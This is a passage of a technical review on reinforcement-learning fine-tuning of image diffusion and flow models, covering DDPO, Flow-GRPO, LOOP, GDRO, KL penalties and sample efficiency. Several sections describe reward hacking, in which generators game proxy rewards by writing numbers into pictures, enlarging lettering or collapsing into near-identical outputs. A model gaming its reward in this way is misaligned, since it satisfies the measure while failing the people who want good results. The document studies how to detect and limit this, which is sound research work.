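# Reward overoptimisation and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of generative models

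## Fine-tuning a generative model on a learned reward

In reward fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained generative model further until its outputs score well on an automatic measure of quality. Pretraining teaches a text-to-image model to imitate a huge collection of captioned pictures, but the model may still draw three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, misspell the word on a shop sign, or produce pictures that few people would pick over the alternatives. People could judge the images during fine-tuning, but a run can need tens of thousands of judgments, so in practice a program scores them. This score, called the proxy reward, captures only part of what people want, and a model that trains on it for long enough can reach higher scores with worse images. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or, in many papers, reward hacking.

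The common safeguards tend to slow training or increase the number of images it needs, and a good deal of research aims to keep the protection without these drawbacks. Much of that work uses image generators, and the way they produce a picture is one reason training takes so much computation.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During pretraining, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to real images until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each application is one denoising step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Flow models, a newer type that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, learn a velocity,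 which is the direction in which to move at each point on the way from noise to image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated the sequence of steps as a decision process, which opened it to reinforcement learning (their method is DDPO). Step numbers count down from $T$, pure noise, to 0, the finished image. The pieces are:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$.
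- The action is the next, less noisy image $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the generator itself, seen as the distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ from which it draws that next image.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step.

The point of this construction is that reinforcement learning has to make good outputs more probable, and for that it needs to know how probable an output was. Nobody can compute this exactly for a finished diffusion image, because countless noisy paths lead to the same picture. A single step is easy, though. The network predicts a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size:

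$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

So the algorithm can look at the path that produced a high-scoring image and raise the probability of each step along it.

Flow models first need a different sampler. Their usual one is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the whole image and leaves nothing further to explore. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the direction of movement, so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. The reward rose slowly when very little noise was added, and far too much noise degraded the images so badly that they earned no reward.

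### What the reward measures

Most learned rewards come from comparisons. An annotator looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one, and a network learns to give the winner the higher score. The standard assumption, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, is that the probability of preferring image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

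$$P(x^w \succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one image scores one point higher than another, it should receive about 73% of the choices between them. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, so the absolute level of a score means nothing under this model. The recorded choices provide evidence only about the kinds of image that were collected.

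Five reward models recur in this literature. The oldest, the LAION aesthetic score, learns to predict ratings of single images, whereas the other four learn from pairwise comparisons. Its training ratings came from a set of photographs and a set of generated pictures, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). The score ignores the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so it does not penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong subject. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, and when they trained a generator on this score, its naturalistic animals became artistic drawings.

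Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built the ImageReward model from hired annotators' rankings of images made from real users' prompts. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built PickScore from the choices of people using a web application to make pictures for themselves. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues used contract annotators and images from several generators, along with some photographs. Its successor HPSv3, by Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, adds images from newer generators and high-quality photographs, and predicts a spread around each score to allow for disagreement among annotators. In the table below, CLIP and BLIP are networks that relate images to text, and Qwen2-VL is a larger vision-language model. The last column gives the share of human choices that each reward predicts correctly on the test pairs of Ma and colleagues.

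| Reward model | Human judgments collected | Underlying network | Accuracy on HPSv3's test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 176,000 ratings | CLIP | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons | BLIP | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons | CLIP | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 comparisons | CLIP | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | Qwen2-VL | 76.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. HPSv3 has an advantage here because the test pairs come from its own dataset. On ImageReward's test pairs its lead is much smaller, at 66.8% against 65.1% for ImageReward. Some of the remaining error reflects human disagreement, since Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs. All these figures describe pairs of images from ordinary generators. Fine-tuning teaches a generator to make images because the reward model scores them highly,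 and the figures give little evidence of accuracy on those images.

Rule-based rewards check something specific instead. GenEval, which Ghosh (2023), in *GenEval*, introduced as a benchmark, runs an object detector over the image and tests whether the right objects are present, in the right number, colour and position. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories, *RAISE* (2026) reports. Liu and colleagues turned the benchmark into a training reward with partial credit. For counting prompts it is

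$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number the detector finds, so three giraffes in place of four earn 0.75. In the released code, according to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), the reward is an average over the clauses of the prompt, with all-or-nothing credit for spatial relations. The other common rule uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image. It gives $r=\max(1-N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits that would correct the text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the length of the requested text.

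Opinions differ on how far to trust such rules. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, says that verifiable rewards give training an objective and stable signal. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, class them as imperfect proxies, like learned reward models, because a rule covers one attribute and ignores the rest of the image. Both descriptions seem right, but the second matters more for overoptimisation, because the rest of an image can deteriorate even when a character reader judges its letters accurately.

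### Reward overoptimisation

He and colleagues give a formal definition. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward, and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average of $R$ over the images that policy $\pi$ produces. The proxy is hackable with respect to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the pretrained generator, if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

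At least one policy that maximises the proxy reward scores lower on the true reward than the model did before fine-tuning.

Suppose a bakery wants pictures of a shop sign reading "BAKERY", and the proxy reward is the OCR rule. The generator can make three kinds of image. A good photograph with two wrong letters has a proxy reward of 0.67 and, say, a true quality of 6 out of 10. A good photograph with the right letters has a proxy reward of 1.00 and a true quality of 9. A smeared, ugly image with the right letters also has a proxy reward of 1.00, but a true quality of 3. The table shows an invented training run.

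| Model | Misspelt, good photo | Correct, good photo | Correct, ugly image | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.77 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Midway | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.97 | 6.9 | 0.87 |
| Late | 0% | 30% | 70% | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.90 |

The late model maximises the proxy and is worse than the reference, so the proxy is hackable. A model that made only correct, good photographs would also maximise the proxy, with a true quality of 9. A hackable proxy therefore allows a bad outcome, but a given training run may not reach it. The definition also excludes milder cases. A model whose true quality rose to 8 and then fell to 7 would still beat the reference, even though the last part of its training made it worse. In common use, and from here on, overoptimisation includes such cases and means that the proxy reward rises while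 true quality falls or stops improving.

Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures matching prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, using a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, and one image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. A subtler form of overoptimisation is collapse, the loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without any restraint, different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Average image-quality scores did not fall, so those averages alone would not have shown the collapse.

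### Staying close to the reference: KL divergence and LoRA

The last column of the bakery table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows quickly when the new model often produces what the old one rarely did. A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. With $\beta=0.1$ the three bakery models score 0.77, 0.88 and 0.81, so the midway model scores highest. With $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is too weak and the late model scores highest. With $\beta=0.5$ the reference does. For image generators, summing over all possible images is infeasible, but the penalty for a single denoising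 step is simple. Both models use Gaussians of the same width, so the divergence is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to limit what training can change. It freezes the original network, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix $W$, giving $W+BA$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an addition of rank 32 (the rank in *Flow-GRPO*) has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Researchers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but switching off the addition also recovers the pretrained model, which a KL penalty needs for comparison.

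### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much reward a method gains per generated sample. One natural unit is the reward query, which is one evaluation of one image. Black and colleagues plot their results against the number of reward queries, arguing that scoring becomes the bottleneck in many practical applications.

Producing the image also takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, each round of training used 256 images at 50 denoising steps each, or 12,800 steps before the round's updates could begin. Each step needs two predictions from the network because their sampler combines one made with the prompt and one made without it. A run of 50,000 images required 2.5 million denoising steps and took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

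The same method can look more or less efficient when measured in other units. Liu and colleagues draw 24 images for each prompt, using 10 denoising steps during training and 40 when testing the finished model. The ten-step images have visible flaws but are good enough to rank against one another, and cutting the steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster with no loss of final reward. A count of reward queries would largely not reflect this speedup, because it comes from generating each image in fewer steps.

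It is hard to compare the efficiency of methods across papers because papers report training in different units. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Flow-GRPO at 0.95 on GenEval after 5,600 training steps and a later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, at 0.97 after 3,800. It gives only GPU hours for another method and only epochs for yet another. Even step counts are hard to compare unless each step uses the same number of images.

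### Two forms of the trade-off

One trade-off between sample efficiency and overoptimisation lies in the choice between policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO use only the value of the reward. They generate images, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward-gradient methods such as DRaFT and AlignProp differentiate the reward model to find how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and pass that information back into the generator. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as relatively less prone to overoptimisation but less sample-efficient, because it must generate its samples in a separate phase from training. The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly finds that training directly on the reward's gradient is efficient but risks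 producing high-scoring, lower-quality images.

The qualifier "relatively" is needed because the miscounted turtles came from a policy-gradient method. There is a choice between families only when the reward has a usable gradient, as learned reward models generally do. Counts of detected giraffes or wrong letters have no such gradient, so reinforcement learning is the natural option for them, however inefficient it is.

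The other form appears within reinforcement learning, in the strength of the penalty. He and colleagues explain that a KL penalty slows learning because the policy moves away from a fixed reference model as it improves. The penalty grows until it dominates the reward, and the updates shrink. The reference model usually earns mediocre rewards, so the penalty also discourages good images that the reference would rarely produce.

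In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward with and without a KL penalty, then scored the results with reward models held out of training. Both versions raised GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95, but the version with the penalty took longer to get there. On DeQA, a held-out model that rates visible distortion, the pretrained generator scored 4.07. The score fell to 2.77 after training without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it.

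## Why policy-gradient methods need so many samples

A policy-gradient method uses a single score for each finished image. The score doesn't show which part of the image produced it or what change would raise it, so training requires generating many images and comparing their scores to find out. The formula that estimates the gradient from these scores gives noisy results and is valid only for images from the current model.

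### The likelihood-ratio gradient

Write $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $J(\theta)=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,r(x)$ for its average reward. Changing the weights does not alter the score of any particular image. It alters how often the generator produces that image, so the gradient of the average reward is $\sum_x r(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$. Nobody can sum over all possible images, but because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, the same quantity is an average over the generator's own output:

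$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Policy-gradient methods use samples to estimate how changing the model's weights would affect the average reward. The algorithm draws some images, finds for each one the change in the weights that would make it more probable, multiplies that change by the image's reward, and averages the results. Statisticians call this the likelihood-ratio or score-function estimator, and in reinforcement learning it is usually called REINFORCE. It does not use the derivative of the reward. According to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026), the estimate is right on average under quite general conditions, but its variance can be high.

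For a diffusion model, $x$ is the whole path from noise to image. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the gradient that Black and colleagues use in DDPO:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

Each step samples from a Gaussian, so making a step more probable means moving its predicted mean towards the noisy image that the sampler drew. That image differs from the mean only by the random noise added at that step. Training therefore moves the mean in the direction of the noise when the finished image scored well, and in the opposite direction when it scored badly. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model used in the experiments, works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. Fifty steps add about 800,000 random numbers, and a single reward is the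 only feedback on all of them.

### One round of DDPO

A training round in its simplest version goes as follows.

1. The current model generates 256 images, and the algorithm stores the noisy image at every step.
2. The reward model scores each finished image.
3. The algorithm subtracts a running average of past scores for the same prompt and divides by their running standard deviation. The result is the advantage. A score of 6.5, for a prompt that has averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, becomes an advantage of +2.
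4. The stored steps go through the network again. The algorithm computes the gradient of each step's log-probability, multiplies it by the image's advantage, adds up the results and updates the weights once.
5. The algorithm discards the batch and starts again.

Policy-gradient methods discard each batch of images after one update because the gradient formula averages over images from the current model. Once the model is updated, the old images come from a slightly different distribution. At about 256 images per update, a run of 50,000 images allows only about 195 updates.

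Black and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which needs fresh data much less often. It generates 10,000 images, gives the better ones more weight, and makes 400 updates on them with the ordinary denoising loss, or 2,000 updates for the same 50,000 images. DDPO still reached higher rewards for the same number of reward queries on all three tasks compared, two based on file size and one on the LAION aesthetic score. Generating smaller batches more often improved the regression method up to a point and then made it worse, and it did not match DDPO at any setting. So by discarding its images and generating new ones, DDPO gets a better direction for each update.

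A policy-gradient method can learn only from what the model happens to generate. The pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues note that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed, since there were no successes to reward. The model improved on it only because it was learning from easier prompts at the same time.

### How noisy the estimate is

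A toy generator makes the noise easy to calculate. Suppose it draws a single number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta=5$ and variance 1, and the reward is $x$ itself. The average reward is $\theta$, so the true gradient is 1. Write $x=5+z$, where $z$ is the random part. The derivative of the log-probability is $x-\theta=z$, and one sample gives the estimate

$$x\,z=(5+z)\,z=5z+z^2.$$

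The gradient estimate $5z + z^2$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, averages 1, the correct value, and has variance $25+2=27$. Most of the variance comes from the $5z$ term. The reward is around 5 whether $z$ is positive or negative, so each sample produces a large update in the direction of its own noise, and these updates cancel only when averaged over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 5 from the reward leaves $z^2$, which still averages 1 but has a variance of only 2. A constant baseline adds no bias because $z$ averages zero.

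The alternative is to differentiate through the sample. Since $x=\theta+z$, the derivative of $x$ with respect to $\theta$ is exactly 1 whatever $z$ was. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) call this the pathwise estimator in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, and reward-gradient methods use the same idea. The last column below is calculated from the standard error of an average, which is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$ for $n$ samples.

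| Estimate of the gradient | Variance of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 27 | 2,700 |
| Likelihood ratio, baseline of 5 | 2 | 200 |
| Derivative through the sample | 0 | 1 |

The baseline matters even more when rewards are large. If every reward were 100 points higher, the variance without a baseline would be 11,027. The overall level of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a baseline is almost necessary.

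The example favours the pathwise estimate because the reward is linear. With a reward of $x^2$, the derivative through the sample also varies, with variance 4, compared with 990 for the likelihood-ratio estimate without a baseline. If the reward is instead 1 when $x$ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, the true gradient is about 0.40, but the derivative through the sample is zero almost everywhere, so more samples would not help. The same problem arises with a count of detected giraffes, which also changes in steps. The likelihood-ratio estimate is still correct on average for such rewards.

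Gradients are harder to estimate for images than for single numbers. Suppose a generator draws 16,384 independent numbers, each with its own mean, and the reward depends only on the first. Even with a perfect baseline, the likelihood-ratio gradient estimate for each of the other 16,383 means has variance 1 around its true value of zero. The comparison is loose because real generators share one set of weights across the whole image, but it gives some idea of why the estimate needs so much averaging. Mohamed and colleagues point out that less noisy gradients allow larger steps and so can shorten training.

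Drawing more samples would reduce the noise, but each one takes a full run of denoising steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of work that followed *Flow-GRPO*, identifies generation as that method's main computational bottleneck.

### Reusing a batch: importance sampling and clipping

One way to lower the bill is to make several updates from each batch. The images then come from an older model, $p_{\text{old}}$, and importance sampling corrects for that by reweighting them:

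$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,r(x)\Big].$$

In the bakery-sign example, images from the reference model can be reweighted to estimate the midway model's average reward, but the estimate from a small batch can be far off. The reference model makes a correct but ugly image 5% of the time and the midway model 30% of the time, so each such image from the reference model gets a weight of 6. Correct, good photographs get a weight of 2.4, and misspelt ones a weight of one seventh. The expected weighted reward is 0.97, the same as the midway model's average. But more than a third of 20-image batches from the reference model contain no correct but ugly image, and the estimates from those batches average only about 0.70. The estimate depends more heavily on a few rare images with large weights as the two models grow further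 apart.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general, deals with this by removing the incentive to move far. Let $\rho$ be the probability ratio for one step and $A$ the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an image with an advantage of 1. Making its steps more probable raises the objective until $\rho$ reaches 1.2. Beyond that there is nothing to gain and the gradient is zero. For an image with a negative advantage, the incentive to make it rarer stops at 0.8. The minimum handles the case where an update has gone the wrong way: if the good image's ratio has fallen to 0.5, the unclipped term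 is the smaller one, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

In the version of DDPO that reuses images, Black and colleagues split each round's 256 images into four groups of 64 and make one update per group, or about 780 updates over 50,000 images. They needed a far smaller $\varepsilon$ than usual, 0.0001. Even if the ratio reached that limit at all 50 denoising steps, the whole path would become only about 0.5% more probable. Such a tight limit restricts how much the model can learn from reused images, and the gain in their experiments was slight.

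In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on scores from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether objects have the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers that the prompt asks for. On unseen prompts, plain REINFORCE reached 0.644 for colour, 0.533 for shape and 0.636 for texture, while DDPO with clipping reached 0.682, 0.566 and 0.691. Adding only a baseline to REINFORCE raised texture to 0.666 but barely changed the other two scores. PPO without clipping was less stable and ended with lower rewards.

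Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, but it does not keep the model near the pretrained one. The ratio is measured against the model at the start of each round, so small moves in the same direction add up over many rounds. KL penalties, discussed later, address this drift.

### More images per prompt: LOOP

DDPO's running average is a slightly stale baseline, because it includes scores from earlier and usually worse versions of the model. Gupta and colleagues propose generating $K$ images for the same prompt at the same time and using each image's companions as its baseline:

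$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

If four images score 5, 6, 7 and 10, the last image has a baseline of 6, the average of the other three scores, and an advantage of 4. Leaving out the image's own score keeps the baseline independent of that image. Using the average of all four scores, 7, would reduce its advantage to 3. The other three advantages would also shrink to three quarters of their size, so the bias only affects scale.

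Their method, leave-one-out PPO (LOOP), combines this baseline with importance sampling and clipping, and has no KL penalty. They updated the whole denoising network after LoRA gave unsatisfactory results, and ran each setting three times. These are average rewards on unseen prompts.

| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Number | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 0.196 | 0.510 | 6.68 |
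| LOOP, K = 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 0.180 | 0.507 | 6.73 |
| LOOP, K = 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 0.197 | 0.524 | 7.12 |
| LOOP, K = 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.214 | 0.542 | 7.71 |

The improvement at $K=4$ is large, but Gupta and colleagues measure sample efficiency in prompts. LOOP generates and scores four images per prompt and DDPO only one, so LOOP has used four times as many reward queries at the same point in training. Running time also rose with $K$, and DDPO was always the fastest.

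LOOP might not win at an equal number of images. Averaging over $K$ independent images divides the variance by $K$ (the proof by Gupta and colleagues mistakenly has $K^2$), but using the same number of images across more prompts would also reduce it. Any advantage per image has to come from the baseline, and a small group gives a poor baseline. In the normal-distribution example, groups that supply their own leave-one-out baselines need $200K/(K-1)$ samples for a standard error of 0.1. That is 400 samples in groups of two, 267 in groups of four and 209 in groups of 24, compared with 200 for the ideal baseline. This fits the table's second row, where LOOP used twice as many images as DDPO and did about equally well. In a small separate experiment on the aesthetic score, however, the leave-one-out baseline beat the running average, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the running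 average is out of date.

The scores in the table are the proxy rewards the models trained on, so they cannot rule out overoptimisation. Gupta and colleagues provide a little evidence on collapse. For four animal prompts, they measured how much the images in a batch differed, and LOOP with $K=4$ had both higher reward and more variety than DDPO.

### GRPO and flow models

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came from language models. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. GRPO replaces that network with the group average, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains, and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

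$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The scores 5, 6, 7 and 10 now give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do the scores 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.05. The division puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale, but it also produces full-sized updates from differences that may be only reward model error. LOOP omits the division, and it slightly outperformed GRPO in a small test that Gupta and colleagues ran on the aesthetic score.

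To use GRPO on a flow model, Liu and colleagues needed a probability for each step, which the usual deterministic sampler does not conveniently supply. Their noisy sampler for *Flow-GRPO* does. With time running from $t=1$ (noise) down to 0, so that $\Delta t$ is negative, one step is

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon .$$

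The first term in the brackets, $v_\theta$, is the model's ordinary velocity. The second corrects for the added noise $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of that noise. Everything except $\epsilon$ is fixed once $x_t$ is known, so each step is again a Gaussian with a known mean and width. PPO's ratio and clipping therefore apply as in DDPO, except that the group advantage replaces the running average. Every denoising step of an image receives the same advantage, regardless of how much that step affected the score.

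The biggest GenEval gains were on the prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium handled worst. *Advantage Weighted Matching* reports that accuracy on the relative position of objects rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and on counting from 0.50 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues report that *Flow-GRPO* beat supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and preference-based training by a wide margin, including versions that kept generating new images.

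This recipe has become the standard starting point. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers since mid-2025, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) still uses both the noisy sampler and the clipped objective. Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation needed for generation. MixGRPO adds noise only within a sliding window of steps and uses a fast deterministic sampler for the rest, and its fastest variant reduces training time by 71%. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier models and corrects the mismatch with importance sampling.

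Other methods do not use step probabilities. Advantage Weighted Matching uses the pretraining loss, weighted by each image's advantage, and Liu, He and Li list it as 24 times faster than *Flow-GRPO*. DiffusionNFT takes a similar approach, raising the likelihood of good images and lowering that of bad ones, and they list it as 25 times more efficient. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in 1,000 steps, but *Flow-GRPO* started from a different set-up, in which the same model scored 0.63. These methods still generate new images throughout training, and the speed-ups come at least partly from using less compute for each image or update.

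The survey also reports a problem with clipping itself. *GRPO-Guard* found that the probability ratios in *Flow-GRPO* runs drift below 1 on average as training goes on. The clipping range stays centred on 1, so a good image's ratio has to rise further before the upper limit clips it. Its method rescales the ratios so that they centre on 1 again.

### Training without new images: GDRO

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove both the likelihood ratio and the repeated generation phase. They generate all the images once with the pretrained model, score them, and train on this fixed pool.

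Their starting point is that reward maximisation with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution, $\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives, for any model, the reward under which that model would be ideal. It is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. To approximate the logarithm they add noise to a stored image, have the current model and the reference model each predict the velocity $v$, and compare the errors:

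$$s_\theta(x)=-\beta'\big(\lVert v-v_\theta\rVert^2-\lVert v-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\beta'$ is $\beta$ times the number of steps. A positive $s_\theta$ means that the current model predicts this image better than the reference does, a sign that the image has become more probable. None of this requires the path that originally produced the image, so any sampler will do.

Training then matches two sets of proportions within a group of images for the same prompt. The target proportions are calculated from the real rewards using $e^{r/\tau}$ with $\tau=0.05$, so rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 become targets of 88%, 12% and almost nothing. The model's own proportions come from the values of $s_\theta$. The loss penalises the mismatch, first for the top place in the group, then for second place among the rest, and so on. This loss depends only on relative values, and Wang and colleagues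 found that the best image was also becoming less probable, though more slowly than the others. They added the ordinary training loss on the best image to stop this.

The table compares GDRO with *Flow-GRPO* on the image generator FLUX.1-dev at matching task rewards. UnifiedReward, a held-out reward model, rated coherence and style from 1 to 5. I calculated the image counts from the published settings. GDRO uses 16 stored images per prompt, and *Flow-GRPO* uses a batch of 576 images, which I assume are newly generated at every step.

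| Model | Task reward | Coherence | Style | Images generated | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, text prompts | 0.584 | 3.76 | 3.26 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.871 | 3.73 | 3.18 | 92,160 | 59.7 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.74 | 3.24 | 314,448 | 29.6 |
| FLUX, GenEval prompts | 0.618 | 3.62 | 3.24 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.852 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 391,680 | 250.3 |
| GDRO | 0.852 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 800,000 | 68.4 |

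GDRO is 2 times as efficient as *Flow-GRPO* in GPU hours on the text task and 3.7 times on GenEval, but it uses about 3.4 and 2 times as many reward queries. The GPU hours appear to cover training alone, and generating the pool would erase the saving if each image took more than about 0.35 GPU-seconds on the text task or 0.8 on GenEval. *Flow-GRPO* spent about 2.3 GPU-seconds per image on both tasks, including generation and training, and Wang and colleagues say that generation takes most of that time. A first GDRO run therefore probably uses more GPU time than the *Flow-GRPO* run it replaces. A smaller pool might be enough, since training used groups of six images. Reusing the pool over repeated runs also recovers the GPU time spent generating it, which matters because the best setting of $\beta'$ differed between the two tasks and a bad one led to collapse.

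GDRO doesn't use the likelihood-ratio estimate, but it is hard to tell whether its gradients are less noisy, because Wang and colleagues did not measure their variance. Training was unstable and collapsed with groups of two images but was stable with groups of four or more, so comparing several images remains important.

The case for GDRO is stronger on overoptimisation. Twenty-one people chose the best of four images from the text task for overall quality. They picked GDRO 33.8% of the time and the original FLUX 33.1%, against 17.9% for Flow-GRPO at the same task reward as GDRO and 8.1% for a Flow-GRPO model trained further, to a reward of 0.95. Flow-GRPO had learned to enlarge the lettering until it crowded out the rest of the picture. The study used only 20 sets of images, and the listed Flow-GRPO settings omit the strength of any KL penalty, which could change the result considerably.

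Wang and colleagues also devised a "corrected score" that combines task reward with UnifiedReward ratings. On the text task, they report 0.570 for GDRO and 0.548 for Flow-GRPO, though applying their formula to their published ratings gives 0.565 for GDRO. GDRO's corrected score also falls eventually if training continues, so a fixed pool slows overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed pool also limits what the model can learn. FLUX already scored around 0.6 on both tasks, so the pool held plenty of good images. But for a prompt the pretrained model never gets right, like the dolphin on a bike, all 16 stored images would be failures, and GDRO has no later sampling round that could produce a success.

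## Why training on reward gradients is fast and prone to collapse

Reward-gradient methods compute how changing each image's pixels would raise its score, so they need far fewer images than policy-gradient methods. But in early experiments with these methods, training soon collapsed.

### How the gradient travels back

Once the starting noise is fixed, the score is a differentiable function of the generator's weights. One update goes as follows.

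1. The generator turns noise into an image, usually with a deterministic sampler.
2. The reward model scores the image, and differentiating the score gives its sensitivity to each pixel.
3. In Stable Diffusion, the gradient passes back through the decoder that turned the compressed image into pixels.
4. The gradient reaches the last denoising step and splits in two. One part shows how to change the weights at that step. The other shows how the score depends on the noisy image that entered the step, and it continues to the step before.
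5. When the gradient has reached the start of the chain, the algorithm adds up the weight changes from all the steps and applies them.

For a flow model, step $i$ computes $x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i\,v_\theta(x_i)$, where $h_i$ is the step size and $v_\theta$ the predicted velocity. Applying the chain rule to all $N$ steps gives

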